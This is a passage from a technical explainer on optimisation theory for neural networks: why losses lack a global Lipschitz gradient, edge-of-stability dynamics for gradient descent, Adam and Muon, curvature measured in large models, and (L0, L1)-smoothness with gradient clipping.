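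The comparison depends on convexity, which Kovalev relaxes only to quasar-convexity, where the loss must still slope downhill along the line to the minimiser. Some networks also violate the new gradient condition. In the network with one hidden unit, if w = t and a = 1/t, the output is 1 and the loss is ½ for every t, but the derivative with respect to a is t. The gradient therefore grows without limit while the loss stays fixed, so no M₀ and M₁ can bound it. The smoothness conditions of Li and colleagues and of Jin and colleagues also imply a bound on the gradient at each level of the loss, so their theorems don't cover this network either.

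## Can a neural network's loss have a Lipschitz gradient everywhere?

The loss of a standard network with two or more trainable layers does not have a Lipschitz gradient everywhere, even if every activation function is smooth. With smooth activations, the curvature is finite at each setting of the weights, but no constant L bounds it at all of them. ReLU networks have the further problem that their gradient jumps, as *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) proves for a single unit.

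### A network with two weights

The smallest example multiplies its input by a weight u and the result by a weight v. For one training example with input 1 and target 1, half the squared error is

f(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

Its gradient is

∇f = ((uv − 1)v, (uv − 1)u),

and differentiating again gives the Hessian

∇²f = [[v², 2uv − 1], [2uv − 1, u²]].

The loss is zero everywhere on the curve uv = 1. There, the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian equal 1 and its determinant, u²v² − 1, is zero. One eigenvalue is therefore zero, and the other is the sum of the diagonal entries, so the sharpness is u² + v². The zero eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve, where the loss is constant, and the sharpness is the curvature across it.

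| (u, v) | Loss | Gradient | Sharpness | Stability limit for η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 100.01 | 0.02 |
| (100, 0.01) | 0 | 0 | about 10,000 | 0.0002 |

All three settings give the same output for every input. A step size of 0.05 is safe near (1, 1), but near (10, 0.1) each step multiplies a small displacement across the curve by about −4. Since u can be arbitrarily large, no single L works.

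The definition of L-smoothness gives the same answer without the Hessian. At (100, 0) the gradient is (0, −100), and at (100, 0.01) it is zero. The gradient changes by 100 over a distance of 0.01, so L must be at least 10,000.

The problem arises from training both weights. If u stays fixed, the loss is a parabola in v with constant curvature u². Using an activation function with a bounded output does not help either. For the network a·tanh(w), with the same input and target, the second derivative with respect to w at w = 0 is a², which again has no upper limit.

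### Why curvature grows with the weights and with depth

Sun uses a longer chain, with loss ½(w₁w₂⋯wₖ − 1)², to illustrate exploding gradients. The derivative with respect to one weight is the error times the product of all the other weights. The second derivative with respect to the same weight is the square of that product. With ten layers, doubling every weight from 1 to 2 raises this second derivative from 1 to 4⁹ = 262,144.

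Ordinary networks have weight matrices instead of single weights, but their gradients have the same structure. The gradient for one layer is a product that includes the weight matrices of all later layers, the slopes of the activation functions, and the output of the earlier layers. *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness* (Mu and Klabjan, 2026) proves a general bound based on this structure. For a feedforward network with k layers, the gradients at two settings of the weights differ by at most the distance between them times a polynomial of degree 2k − 2 in the sizes of the weights at both settings. The bound covers linear, tanh, sigmoid, softplus and smoothed ReLU activations, with squared error or binary cross-entropy as the loss. For k = 2 the degree is 2, which matches the growth of u² + v².

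### Two small classifiers

The gradient can also fail to be Lipschitz everywhere when the loss is not squared error. In *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Patel, Zhang and Tian (2021) gave two counterexamples that use the usual loss for classification, and they knew of no existing global analysis of SGD that covered either example.

Their Proposition 1 concerns a feedforward network with four weights in a chain, linear activations and a sigmoid output, which turns the product p = W₁W₂W₃W₄ times the input into a probability. The data consist of input 0 with label 0 and input 1 with label 1, each with probability ½. The loss is binary cross-entropy plus a ridge penalty, ½ΣWᵢ². Input 0 always produces the probability ½, so only the other example and the penalty contribute to the gradient. Its first component is

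W₁ − ½W₂W₃W₄/(1 + eᵖ).

The proof compares the gradient at the weights (1, −1, t, t) and (1, −1, t, 0). At (1, −1, t, t), the product p of the weights is −t², so for large t the network assigns the label 1 a probability near zero. The factor 1/(1 + eᵖ) is then close to 1 and does not offset the growth of W₂W₃W₄. At (1, −1, t, 0), W₂W₃W₄ is zero. The gradient's first component therefore differs by at least t²/4 between two points only |t| apart, so the Lipschitz condition fails for any constant L once |t| exceeds 4L.

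The Hessian grows faster. At (0, t, t, t) its top left entry is t⁶/8 + 1, which is 125,001 for t = 10. The exponent 6 is the degree that Mu and Klabjan's bound allows for four layers. The 1 comes from the penalty, which adds 1 to the curvature in every direction and so neither causes nor fixes the lack of a Lipschitz gradient.

The loss can have large curvature even where the network predicts well. Patel and Varner (2024), in *Recent Advances in Non-convex Smoothness Conditions*, dropped the penalty and considered the weights (1/n, 1, 1, n ln n). For n = 1,000, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, but the second derivative of its cross-entropy on that example with respect to the first weight is about 47,600. They also extended the counterexample to linear networks of any width with at least four layers.

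Proposition 2 of Patel and colleagues concerns a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one number at a time and applies the same weights at each step. Its hidden state h starts at zero and becomes W₁h + W₂z when the network reads the number z. The data are two equally likely sequences, (1, 0, 0, 0) with label 1 and (0, 0, 0, 0) with label 0. On the first sequence, the state becomes W₂ and is then multiplied by W₁ at each of the three remaining steps, so the sigmoid receives W₁³W₂. The loss is again cross-entropy with a ridge penalty.

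At W₂ = 0, the derivative with respect to W₂ is −W₁³/4. Moving from (0, 0) to (t, 0) changes it by t³/4 over a distance of t, so again no constant L satisfies the Lipschitz condition. Only two weights are trainable, but using W₁ repeatedly has the same effect as adding layers. A longer sequence would raise the exponent.

Both propositions also establish that the variance of the stochastic gradients is unbounded and that (L₀, L₁)-smoothness fails.

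### Normalisation layers

The examples so far have high curvature where some weights are large. In networks with normalisation layers, curvature can also be high where weights are small. A normalisation layer subtracts the mean of the values it receives and divides by their standard deviation. Batch normalisation computes both over the examples in a batch, and layer normalisation computes them over the units in a layer. If all the weights w that feed into such a layer grow by a factor c > 0, so do the mean and the standard deviation, and the factor cancels. The loss is then scale-invariant in these weights:

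f(cw) = f(w).

Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives c∇f(cw) = ∇f(w), and differentiating again gives c²∇²f(cw) = ∇²f(w). The gradient therefore scales as 1/c and the Hessian as 1/c². For c = 0.1, the gradient is 10 times as long and the curvature 100 times as large, although the network computes the same function. A step size limit of 0.02 therefore falls to 0.0002. As c goes to zero, the curvature grows without bound unless the Hessian at w is zero.

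For example, the function w₂²/(w₁² + w₂²) depends only on the direction of w, and its curvature in the w₂ direction rises from 2 at (1, 0) to 200 at (0.1, 0).

Without weight decay, gradient descent on a scale-invariant loss moves the weights away from the origin. Lyu, Li and Arora (2022) give a short proof in *Understanding the Generalization Benefit of Normalization Layers* that the gradient of such a loss is perpendicular to the weights. By the Pythagorean theorem, each step then increases ‖w‖² by η²‖∇f‖². Weight decay works against this growth by shrinking the weights a little at every step.

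In *Weight-norm Criticality*, Li, Zhou and Xu (2026) studied what happens when weight decay shrinks the weight norm. For a fixed step size η, stability requires the scale-invariant weights w to have a norm of at least √(ηρ/2), where ρ is the sharpness of their Hessian block times ‖w‖² and does not change when w is rescaled. They prove that only part of the network needs to be scale-invariant, because the sharpness of the whole loss is at least that of this block. In the two-variable example at points (r, 0), ρ is 2, so a step size of 0.01 requires a norm of at least 0.1.

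In a ResNet-50 image classifier, shrinking only the scale-invariant weights raised the sharpness, as the bound predicts. Stronger weight decay made sudden jumps in the loss more frequent, both in ResNet-50 and in a language model with 187 million parameters. Small networks without normalisation did not show the same behaviour on the MNIST handwritten digits.

Transformers, the architecture of current language models, are not exactly scale-invariant. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) lists biases, weight decay, residual connections and the last unnormalised layer among the reasons. Implementations also add a small constant to the divisor to avoid division by zero. This stops the 1/c² growth once the weights are small enough for the constant to matter, but the curvature may already be enormous by then.

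### Smoothness on a bounded set

People usually defend L-smoothness by arguing that training never visits most of these places. If the activation functions and the loss are twice continuously differentiable, the Hessian is a continuous function of the parameters, so its norm has a maximum on any closed, bounded set. The loss is therefore L-smooth on every ball around the origin, with a constant L_R that depends on the radius R. For the two-weight network, L_R is exactly 1.5R² + 1, or 151 for R = 10. If the weights are exactly scale-invariant, the set must also exclude a neighbourhood of zero, so it cannot be a ball around the origin.

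A convergence proof can use L_R only if the iterates, and the line segments between them, stay in the ball when the step size is chosen based on L_R. A decreasing loss ensures this for x⁴ but not for the two-weight network, because the points where the network's loss is no higher than its starting value include the whole curve uv = 1, along which both the weights and the curvature are unbounded.

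An argument specific to this network does bound the weights. One step of gradient descent multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²(uv − 1)², so the difference cannot grow in size when η is small. If the loss also does not rise, uv stays bounded, and together these facts bound u² + v². Starting from (1, 0), u² + v² never exceeds √17 ≈ 4.1 and the curvature never exceeds 5.2, so any step size up to 0.38 is safe. The argument relies on the loss depending on the weights only through their product. For very wide networks, other arguments show that the iterates stay near their starting point.

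A more general remedy is to add a penalty (λ/2)‖x‖² to the loss. Since the original loss is never negative, a low total implies small weights. But the resulting curvature bound may be too large to be useful. With λ = 0.0001 and the same start at (1, 0), the penalty guarantees only that ‖x‖² stays below about 10,000. This gives a curvature bound of about 15,000 and a guaranteed step size of about 0.00013. With small steps, gradient descent actually ends close to (1, 1), where the sharpness is about 2 and steps of up to about 1 would be stable.

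Another option is to project the parameters back into a ball after every step, but Sun points out that this creates a constrained problem, for which SGD is harder to analyze. If each step size is instead tied to the local curvature, the step sizes may shrink so fast that their sum is finite, and the standard proof then no longer works.

Without a penalty, the iterates may leave every bounded set. *SAD Neural Networks* (Kranz, Gallon and colleagues, 2025) studies fully connected networks with smooth activations such as tanh, softplus and GELU, trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero. It proves that the flow either converges to a stationary point or goes to infinity. If the target is a polynomial of degree at least 2, and the network and data set are large enough, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero but never reach it. In that case, every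 flow that starts with a low enough loss goes to infinity.

Softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), shows why. Write s for this function. Its second derivative at zero is ¼, so the expression

(4/h²)(s(hx) + s(−hx) − 2s(0))

approaches x² as h goes to zero. Each reduction in h improves the fit but requires larger output weights, with 4/h² equal to 400 at h = 0.1 and 40,000 at h = 0.01. Kranz and colleagues also trained networks with SGD and Adam, and saw the parameter norm grow as the loss fell, including on MNIST. Their theorems do not cover these methods, and an L2 penalty or weight decay rules out the divergence.

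Curvature does not always grow with the weights. When a linear classifier separates the training data perfectly, minimizing its logistic loss also drives the weights to infinity, yet the curvature for an input z never exceeds ‖z‖²/4. Networks with several layers have no such general limit.

Patel and colleagues proved a theorem that does not assume bounded iterates. It requires a Lipschitz constant for the gradient and a bound on the second moment of the stochastic gradients only on each bounded set, with no limit on how fast either grows as the set expands. Their full theorem allows somewhat weaker conditions. If the step sizes have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, then with probability one SGD either converges to a stationary point or goes to infinity. The theorem covers both of their classifiers but gives no convergence rate. Even with smoothness on bounded sets, common methods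 can drive the loss to infinity while the gradient stays away from zero, as happens on specially constructed functions cited by Patel and Varner.

Even if the iterates provably stay in a modest region, depth can make the Lipschitz constant too large to be useful. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that, in networks with batch normalisation, the sensitivity of the output to the weights can grow exponentially with depth, even when every weight matrix has norm at most 1 and the activations are linear. This is a worst-case result about the output, not the gradient of the loss. But for half the squared error, at weights that fit the data exactly, the sharpness is the square of the output's local sensitivity (up to averaging over examples), just as u² + v² is the squared length of the gradient of uv.

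A network's design can reduce such growth. In a residual network, each layer adds α times the output of a branch to its input. According to *On the Depth Transfer of Neural Optimizers via L-Smoothness* (2026), a change in one layer's output then grows by a factor of at most 1 + Cα in each later layer, for some constant C. With C = 1 and α = 1, the bound over a hundred layers is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Setting α = 1/100 reduces it to about 2.7.

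## How large is the curvature measured during training, and what sets it?

No constant bounds a network's curvature everywhere, but the curvature along a real training run is finite and measurable. It is often large, and in many runs the step size determines how large. When the step size falls, the curvature tends to rise until it reaches the new limit of stability. Convergence theorems instead assume that the loss has a fixed L and that the user chooses a step size to suit it.

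### How to measure curvature

The Hessian of a model with 100 million parameters has 10¹⁶ entries, too many to store, but power iteration can find the sharpness without storing them. It starts from a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with Hv/‖Hv‖, where H is the Hessian. Each multiplication scales the component of v along an eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the component with the largest eigenvalue in absolute size becomes dominant, and v·Hv approaches that eigenvalue. If the two largest eigenvalues are 100 and 50, ten multiplications shrink the component for 50 by a factor of about 1,000 relative to the component for 100. *Momentum Streams for Optimizer-Inspired Transformers* (2026) describes computing Hv by differentiating twice, without building H.

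This still takes a lot of computation for large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fast attention code these models run on usually does not implement second derivatives, and that the iteration may take hundreds of rounds or fail to converge. Most studies have therefore used models with around 10 million parameters. For example, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) computes the true sharpness throughout the pretraining of Pythia-14m, a language model with 14 million parameters, to check that an estimate needing less computation follows it closely.

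Tran and colleagues measure curvature without second derivatives by dividing the change in the gradient between successive iterates by the distance moved. This takes only one extra gradient on the current batch zₜ. The ratio can be much smaller than the curvature in the steepest directions if the step avoids them, but it tracked the sharpness closely in two networks trained on CIFAR-10.

Kalra and colleagues estimate curvature without computing any gradients beyond the one that training already computes. They find the smallest step size η_c at which a step in the optimiser's current direction would raise the loss, and call 2/η_c the critical sharpness. The search doubles or halves a trial step size and then bisects, which usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For f(x) = 50x², η_c is 0.02 and the critical sharpness is 100, the true curvature. For gradient descent on a quadratic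 loss with many parameters, the critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so it can be well below the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue.

### The edge of stability

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained standard networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradient descent and found that the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then hovered there. The loss then no longer fell at every step, but it kept falling over long stretches. They called the rise progressive sharpening and the regime after it the edge of stability.

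At η = 0.02 the threshold is 100, and at η = 0.01 it is 200. Halving the step size therefore roughly doubles the sharpness the network reaches, if training lasts long enough.

Suppose a user measures a sharpness of 100 in the first of these runs and then uses the textbook step size η = 1/L = 0.01. In the new run the sharpness climbs to 200, which is again the limit 2/η. Setting η = 1/200 raises the limit to 400. In these runs η determines the observed L, so no measurement from an earlier run gives a safe step size for the next one. This pattern ends only when η is so small that the sharpness stops rising before it reaches 2/η.

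### Why the loss can still fall

At a sharpness of 2/η, the factor 1 − Lη/2 in the descent lemma is zero, so the lemma guarantees no decrease. Gradient descent diverges on a quadratic loss with a slightly higher sharpness, as it does on 50x² at η = 0.021. But network losses are not quadratic, and their third derivatives can stop the divergence. Damian, Nichani and Lee proposed this explanation in 2022 and called it self-stabilisation.

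Write S(x) for the sharpness at x and w for the matching eigenvector, with length 1. Suppose gradient descent bounces between x + aw and x − aw, on opposite walls of a valley. The parts of the two gradients that point across the valley cancel, and for small a the average of the gradients is approximately

∇f(x) + (a²/2)∇S(x).

On average, then, gradient descent moves downhill on the loss plus a²/2 times the sharpness. Wider oscillations push it harder towards flatter regions. Once the sharpness drops below 2/η, the oscillations shrink, the push weakens, and progressive sharpening resumes.

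The two-weight network with loss ½(uv − 1)² corrects itself in this way within a few steps. At η = 0.5, its stability limit is 4. Gradient descent starts at (2.2, 0.5), where the loss is 0.005 and the sharpness is about 5.1, above this limit. The error uv − 1 changes sign and grows in size with each step, and the loss reaches about 0.44 by step 7. Each step also shrinks the difference between u² and v², which lowers the sharpness, and this happens fastest when the error is large. By step 11 the loss is below its starting value, and the run converges to a minimum with a sharpness of about 2.9.

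That endpoint is well below the limit of 4, whereas real networks tend to finish just under their limit. Zhu, Wang and colleagues noted this gap in two-layer networks and matrix factorisation in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022). They constructed a simple function without the gap and explained why its final sharpness is close to 2/η, with a proof that covers a large region of starting points.

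The averaging argument also explains the long-term decrease in the loss. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) models the optimiser's time-averaged path with a differential equation called the central flow. With one unstable direction, the flow follows the averaged gradient above, with a² chosen to keep the sharpness at 2/η. The penalty then cancels the part of the motion that would raise the sharpness, leaving the component of −∇f perpendicular to ∇S, along which the loss cannot rise. The iterates lie on the valley walls, where the loss is higher than on the averaged path by about a²/η. For η = 0.02 and a = 0.1 the difference is 0.5, so the loss at the iterates can fluctuate while the loss along the averaged path falls steadily.

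Central flows accurately predicted the long-term trajectories of small networks in experiments, but they are not a convergence theorem. Cohen, Damian and colleagues report that computing the flows is feasible only for small networks on small datasets. They also report that the flows lose accuracy at very large step sizes and are less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. The flows may also fail for networks with ReLU units.

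### The threshold for Adam

Adam divides each coordinate of its update by pᵢ = √v̂ᵢ + δ, so its stability depends on a rescaled Hessian, with entry (i, j) divided by √(pᵢpⱼ). The largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the preconditioned sharpness. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives its threshold as

(2/η) · (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁).

At β₁ = 0.9 the second factor is 19, so the threshold is 38/η. The factor comes from momentum. If a gradient changes sign at every step, most of it cancels in Adam's exponential moving average of gradients, which keeps only (1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁) of its size, or one nineteenth.

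Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, tested this prediction in full-batch training. They first froze Adam's divisors, which turns it into gradient descent with momentum on rescaled coordinates. The preconditioned sharpness settled near 38/η at every step size they tried. When they let the divisors adapt as usual, the preconditioned sharpness of a fully connected network on CIFAR-10 again settled at 38/η, both with Adam and with seven other adaptive methods.

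At η = 0.001 the threshold is 38,000, which applies to the preconditioned sharpness rather than the curvature of the loss itself. If √v̂ is about 0.01 in every coordinate, a preconditioned sharpness of 38,000 corresponds to an ordinary sharpness of 380. Since v̂ changes during the run, the ordinary sharpness can keep rising while the preconditioned sharpness stays at its threshold. Weight decay has little effect on the threshold. Kalra and colleagues prove that a decay strength of γ lowers a threshold of 2/η to 2/η − γ, so at η = 0.001 a decay of 0.1 lowers it from 2,000 to 1,999.9.

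### What changes with random batches

With random batches, SGD can be unstable in a direction even if the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η. Suppose the curvature in one direction is 200 on half of the batches and 0 on the others, so the full loss has curvature 100. Full-batch gradient descent is stable in this direction up to η = 0.02. SGD multiplies a displacement by 1 − 200η on half of its steps and leaves it unchanged on the rest. The mean square displacement stays bounded only if (1 − 200η)² ≤ 1, which requires η ≤ 0.01. At η = 0.01, SGD reaches its stability limit when the full-loss sharpness is 100, half of 2/η.

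Cohen, Kaur and colleagues suspected that the edge of stability might also apply to SGD if some other quantity replaced the sharpness. In 2024, Andreyev and Beneventano proposed such a quantity, "batch sharpness", which stays near 2/η. Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, point out that most of the supporting experiments used plain SGD on small image datasets, and that batch sharpness does not reduce to the ordinary sharpness when the batch is the full dataset.

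### Values from larger models

Tran and colleagues measured the gradient-change ratio in settings closer to practice. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and on the much larger ImageNet, and two language models on web-scale text: BERT, with 110 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 124 million. They trained each model using both AdamW and SGD with momentum, at tuned step sizes. The ratio stayed bounded in every run, but in many cases the bound was between 10³ and 10⁶.

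With constants this large, the classical guarantees have little practical value. For an initial loss gap Δ of 10 and a target gradient norm ε of 0.1, the gradient descent bound of 2LΔ/ε² is 2 million steps if L is 10³ and 2 billion if L is 10⁶. The BERT and GPT-2 runs lasted one million steps. The comparison is rough because the ratio describes the loss on a single batch, whose curvature can exceed that of the full loss.

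The ratio rose when the step size fell. This happened towards the end of the CIFAR-10 and BERT runs, as the step size approached zero, and at each scheduled cut on ImageNet. When Tran and colleagues repeated the runs with constant step sizes, the ratio in most of them dropped quickly, then climbed steadily and levelled off, much as the sharpness does in full-batch training. The schedule is therefore partly responsible for the high values at the end of a normal run.

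Kalra and colleagues found the same dependence in OLMo-2 7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, using checkpoints released from the whole of training. The critical sharpness fell rapidly at the start and then rose throughout 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and another 50 billion tokens of training on selected data. The step size decreased for nearly all of that time, reaching about 19% of its peak by the end of pretraining, which raises the stability limit more than fivefold. In smaller GPT-style models trained with AdamW, the preconditioned sharpness fell while the step size warmed up, stayed at the stability limit while the step size was constant, and rose again during the final decay.

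Cai and colleagues asked how close pretraining is to the limit, in models of up to 787 million parameters. They replaced the loss at a checkpoint with its quadratic approximation and continued the run with different step sizes. Training on the approximation diverged at every step size because the Hessian had negative eigenvalues. For example, a displacement along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −5 grows by 5% per step at η = 0.01, or about 130-fold in a hundred steps. A smaller step size only delays the divergence. The real run stayed stable, so the true loss must curve back upwards in directions where the quadratic decreases without bound.

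With a correction for negative curvature, the quadratic model had a sharp stability limit near the step size used in training. In one run, it stayed stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times that step size and diverged at 1.2 times. Most checkpoints behaved similarly, but the edge of stability disappeared once the step size had decayed far enough or when the batch was too small.

Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, disagree about small batches. They trained a 150-million-parameter model on 3 billion tokens with batches of 1, 64 and 1,024 sequences, and varied both the step size and the batch size from each checkpoint. Small and medium batches put training at a limit set by gradient noise, as in the example with curvatures 0 and 200, while large batches put it at the limit that Cohen, Kaur and colleagues described. They argue that Cai and colleagues could not separate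 the two instabilities because they varied only the step size. The two groups also handle negative curvature differently in their quadratic models, and their disagreement about small batches remains unresolved.

Meterez and colleagues also measured how long a quadratic approximation stays accurate. An approximation made 10% of the way through training predicted the fall in loss to within a tenth for at most 0.3% of the total training budget. One made at 90% did so for at least 8.4%, and the longest stretch tested was 10%. Curvature measured early in training therefore goes out of date quickly, while late in training a single quadratic describes a substantial part of the run.

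Muon, a newer optimiser for language models, has its own version of the threshold. It replaces the gradient of each weight matrix with a matrix whose nonzero singular values are all 1, so steps do not shrink with the gradient. The corresponding sharpness measure divides the curvature by a norm of the gradient. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied Muon without momentum on models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters, and found that this measure settles near 2/η. The peak step sizes for the 130-million-parameter model ranged from 0.02 to 0.12, which lowers the threshold from 100 to about 17.

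Two other signs of the edge occur together in one dimension, where a step at the threshold leaves the loss unchanged and the next step exactly reverses it. Muon's steps often left the loss nearly unchanged, but successive steps were far from opposite. In the two smaller models, Chen and colleagues also raised the step size partway through training. This could increase the loss at first and still give a lower validation loss at the end of the schedule. A theory that requires the loss to fall at every step would rule out such a step size.

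### Does the standard proof describe these runs?

A large L weakens a bound without making the proof wrong, so Tran and colleagues also measured the inner products on which the proofs rely. For convex losses, the key inequality is that ∇f(xₜ)·(xₜ − x⋆) is at least f(xₜ) − f(x⋆). They added up each side over the run, took the final parameters of an earlier run as x⋆, and called the quotient the convexity ratio:

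Σₜ ∇f(xₜ)·(xₜ − x⋆) / Σₜ (f(xₜ) − f(x⋆)).

For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. If the ratio is K, between 0 and 1, the usual proof still works, but its bound is worse by a factor of 1/K. If the ratio is negative, the downhill direction on balance points away from where the earlier run ended, and the proof fails.

For nonconvex losses, the proof relies on steps that point downhill. Multiplying a step by the gradient that produced it would give a biased answer, since both depend on the same batch. Tran and colleagues use the gradient of the next batch at the new point,

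∇f(xₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁)·(xₜ₊₁ − xₜ),

and call it the update correlation. In tests on convex problems it was negative on average, as the theory predicts.

| Task | Convexity ratio | Average update correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | consistent with convexity for AdamW; above 0.5 for SGD with momentum | positive |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | too low for the convex argument | positive |
| BERT | between 0.1 and 1 | positive |
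| GPT-2 on the Pile | negative | negative; positive after shuffling |

The convex argument could therefore still apply to CIFAR-10 and BERT, with a bound up to ten times worse for BERT, but not to ImageNet or GPT-2. Convexity between neighbouring iterates is a weaker property and is little evidence that the argument applies. GPT-2's loss looked convex from one step to the next, but its convexity ratio was negative.

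GPT-2 on the Pile was the only deep learning run with a negative update correlation. The sign became positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or switched to another text collection, C4. They do not identify the cause. One possibility is that neighbouring batches of unshuffled text resemble each other. The next batch's gradient would then tend to point the same way as the one training had just followed, which would bias the measurement towards negative values.

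A positive correlation means that, at the new point, the loss rises in the direction of the step just taken. With exact gradients and η < 1/L, L-smoothness forbids this, because the gradient cannot change enough in one step to reverse its slope along that step. It does not mean that the loss went up. For f(x) = 50x² and η = 0.015, gradient descent moves from x = 1 to −0.5, and the loss falls from 50 to 12.5. The new gradient is −50 and the step was −1.5, so the correlation is +75. More generally, for a quadratic loss and a step s,

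∇f(xₜ₊₁)·s = f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ) + ½ s·Hs.

If the loss falls and the correlation is positive, the curvature term ½ s·Hs must be larger than the decrease in loss. We would expect this if the optimiser bounces between the walls of a narrow valley, as Tran and colleagues suggest. Gradient noise also adds to the curvature term by causing random movement across the valley. The SGD inequality still holds in such a run, but it no longer guarantees a decrease, because its noise term is roughly as large as its progress term or larger.

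Replacing L-smoothness with a weaker condition alone would not repair the argument, because proofs that let curvature grow with the gradient norm also rely on the inner product that Tran and colleagues tested. A successful analysis would need another way to account for progress. One candidate is to compare each step with the direction towards the minimiser of the loss plus a quadratic penalty on the distance from the current point. This applies to weakly convex losses, which become convex when a large enough quadratic is added, but checking it on a network would mean solving a new optimisation problem at every measured step. Another is to multiply each step by a random factor, which makes a version of the update correlation equal to the expected change in loss without any smoothness assumption.

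## What can be proved if curvature may grow with the gradient?

L-smoothness sets one limit on the curvature for the whole parameter space. *Why Gradient Clipping Accelerates Training* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2019) proposed a weaker condition, in which the limit grows with the size of the gradient, to explain why clipping, already standard in language modelling, speeds up training. Under this condition, gradient clipping has a better worst-case guarantee than gradient descent with a fixed step size.

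### Where the condition comes from

Zhang and colleagues trained AWD-LSTM, a three-layer recurrent language model, on the Penn Treebank, a text collection with 887,000 training words. They used SGD with the model's usual step size of 30 and clipping threshold of 0.25. Every five steps during the first pass through the data, they estimated the full gradient from a tenth of the training set. To estimate local smoothness, they computed the gradient at several points between one iterate and the next, divided each change in the gradient by the distance moved, and kept the largest ratio.

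On logarithmic axes, this ratio rose with the gradient norm. Zhang and colleagues turned the pattern into a linear bound:

‖∇²f(x)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖ for every x.

A loss with this property is (L₀, L₁)-smooth, and setting L₁ = 0 gives L-smoothness. No single L bounds the curvature of x⁴ everywhere, but the function satisfies the condition with L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 4. Its slope is 4x³ and its curvature is 12x², so at x = 10 the curvature is 1,200 and the limit is 16,001. At x = 0.5 the curvature and the limit are both exactly 3. Any pair with L₁ > 0 and L₀ at least 16/L₁² also works for x⁴. The exponential eˣ, whose slope and curvature are equal, satisfies the condition with L₀ = 0 and L₁ = 1.

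Zhang and colleagues explain the correlation by pointing to factors that the gradient and the Hessian share. In the chain of weights with loss ½(w₁w₂⋯wₖ − 1)², for example, the first and second derivatives with respect to one weight both contain the product of the other weights, so large weights tend to make both derivatives large. They derive the same structure for linear networks with weight matrices, and present the link as a conjecture. The shared factors don't prove the link, because the gradient also contains the error and vanishes when the network fits the data exactly, even though large weights can still make the curvature large.

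The correlation was absent when they trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, but appeared when they used clipping and a large step size. Their explanation is that clipping lets a run pass through steep, highly curved regions, whereas an unclipped run needs a small step size and stays where the curvature varies little.

### Why clipping suits the condition

The descent lemma needs a limit on the curvature along the whole step, but the condition relates curvature to the gradient at the same point. A proof must therefore first show that the gradient cannot grow much during one step. Moving a small distance r changes the gradient norm by at most r(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖), so the quantity L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖ grows at most exponentially, by a factor of e^(L₁r) over a distance r. Within a distance of 1/L₁ from x, the curvature is thus at most

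e(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖), with e ≈ 2.72.

Over such a short step, the usual descent lemma applies with this value in place of L. Setting the step size to its inverse,

η = 1/(e(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖)),

makes the step shorter than 1/L₁, as the argument requires, and lowers the loss by at least

‖∇f(x)‖²/(2e(L₀ + L₁‖∇f(x)‖)).

Apart from the constant e, the safe step size is 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖). If the gradient norm is well below L₀/L₁, this is close to 1/L₀, and the method behaves like ordinary gradient descent. If the gradient norm is well above L₀/L₁, the step size is close to 1/(L₁‖∇f‖), so each step is about 1/L₁ long however steep the loss is.

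Clipped gradient descent does nearly the same thing. With threshold c, its update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η min{1, c/‖∇f(xₜ)‖}∇f(xₜ).

If η = 1/L₀ and the threshold is c = L₀/L₁, the update multiplies the gradient by the smaller of 1/L₀ and 1/(L₁‖∇f‖), which is between one and two times 1/(L₀ + L₁‖∇f‖). With L₀ = 1 and L₁ = 10, the threshold is 0.1, so the step size stays at 1 for a gradient of norm 0.01 but falls to 0.0001 for a gradient of norm 1,000.

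Zhang and colleagues use a step size of 1/(10L₀) to allow for the constants. They assume that f is twice differentiable, bounded below and (L₀, L₁)-smooth near the points whose loss is at most the starting loss. With exact gradients and an initial loss gap Δ, clipped gradient descent then finds an ε-stationary point in at most

20L₀Δ/ε² + 20 max{1, L₁²}Δ/L₀

steps. The first term dominates for small ε, and it does not contain L₁.

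### How much slower is a fixed step size?

A fixed step size must be small enough for the steepest region. Let M be the largest gradient norm at any point where the loss is no higher than at the start. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for L₀ ≥ 1, L₁ ≥ 1 and M > 1, gradient descent with any fixed step size needs at least

L₁M(Δ − 5ε/8)/(8ε²(ln M + 1))

steps in the worst case. They also prove an upper bound of 4(L₁M + L₀)Δ/ε², so for large M the dependence on M is settled up to a logarithm.

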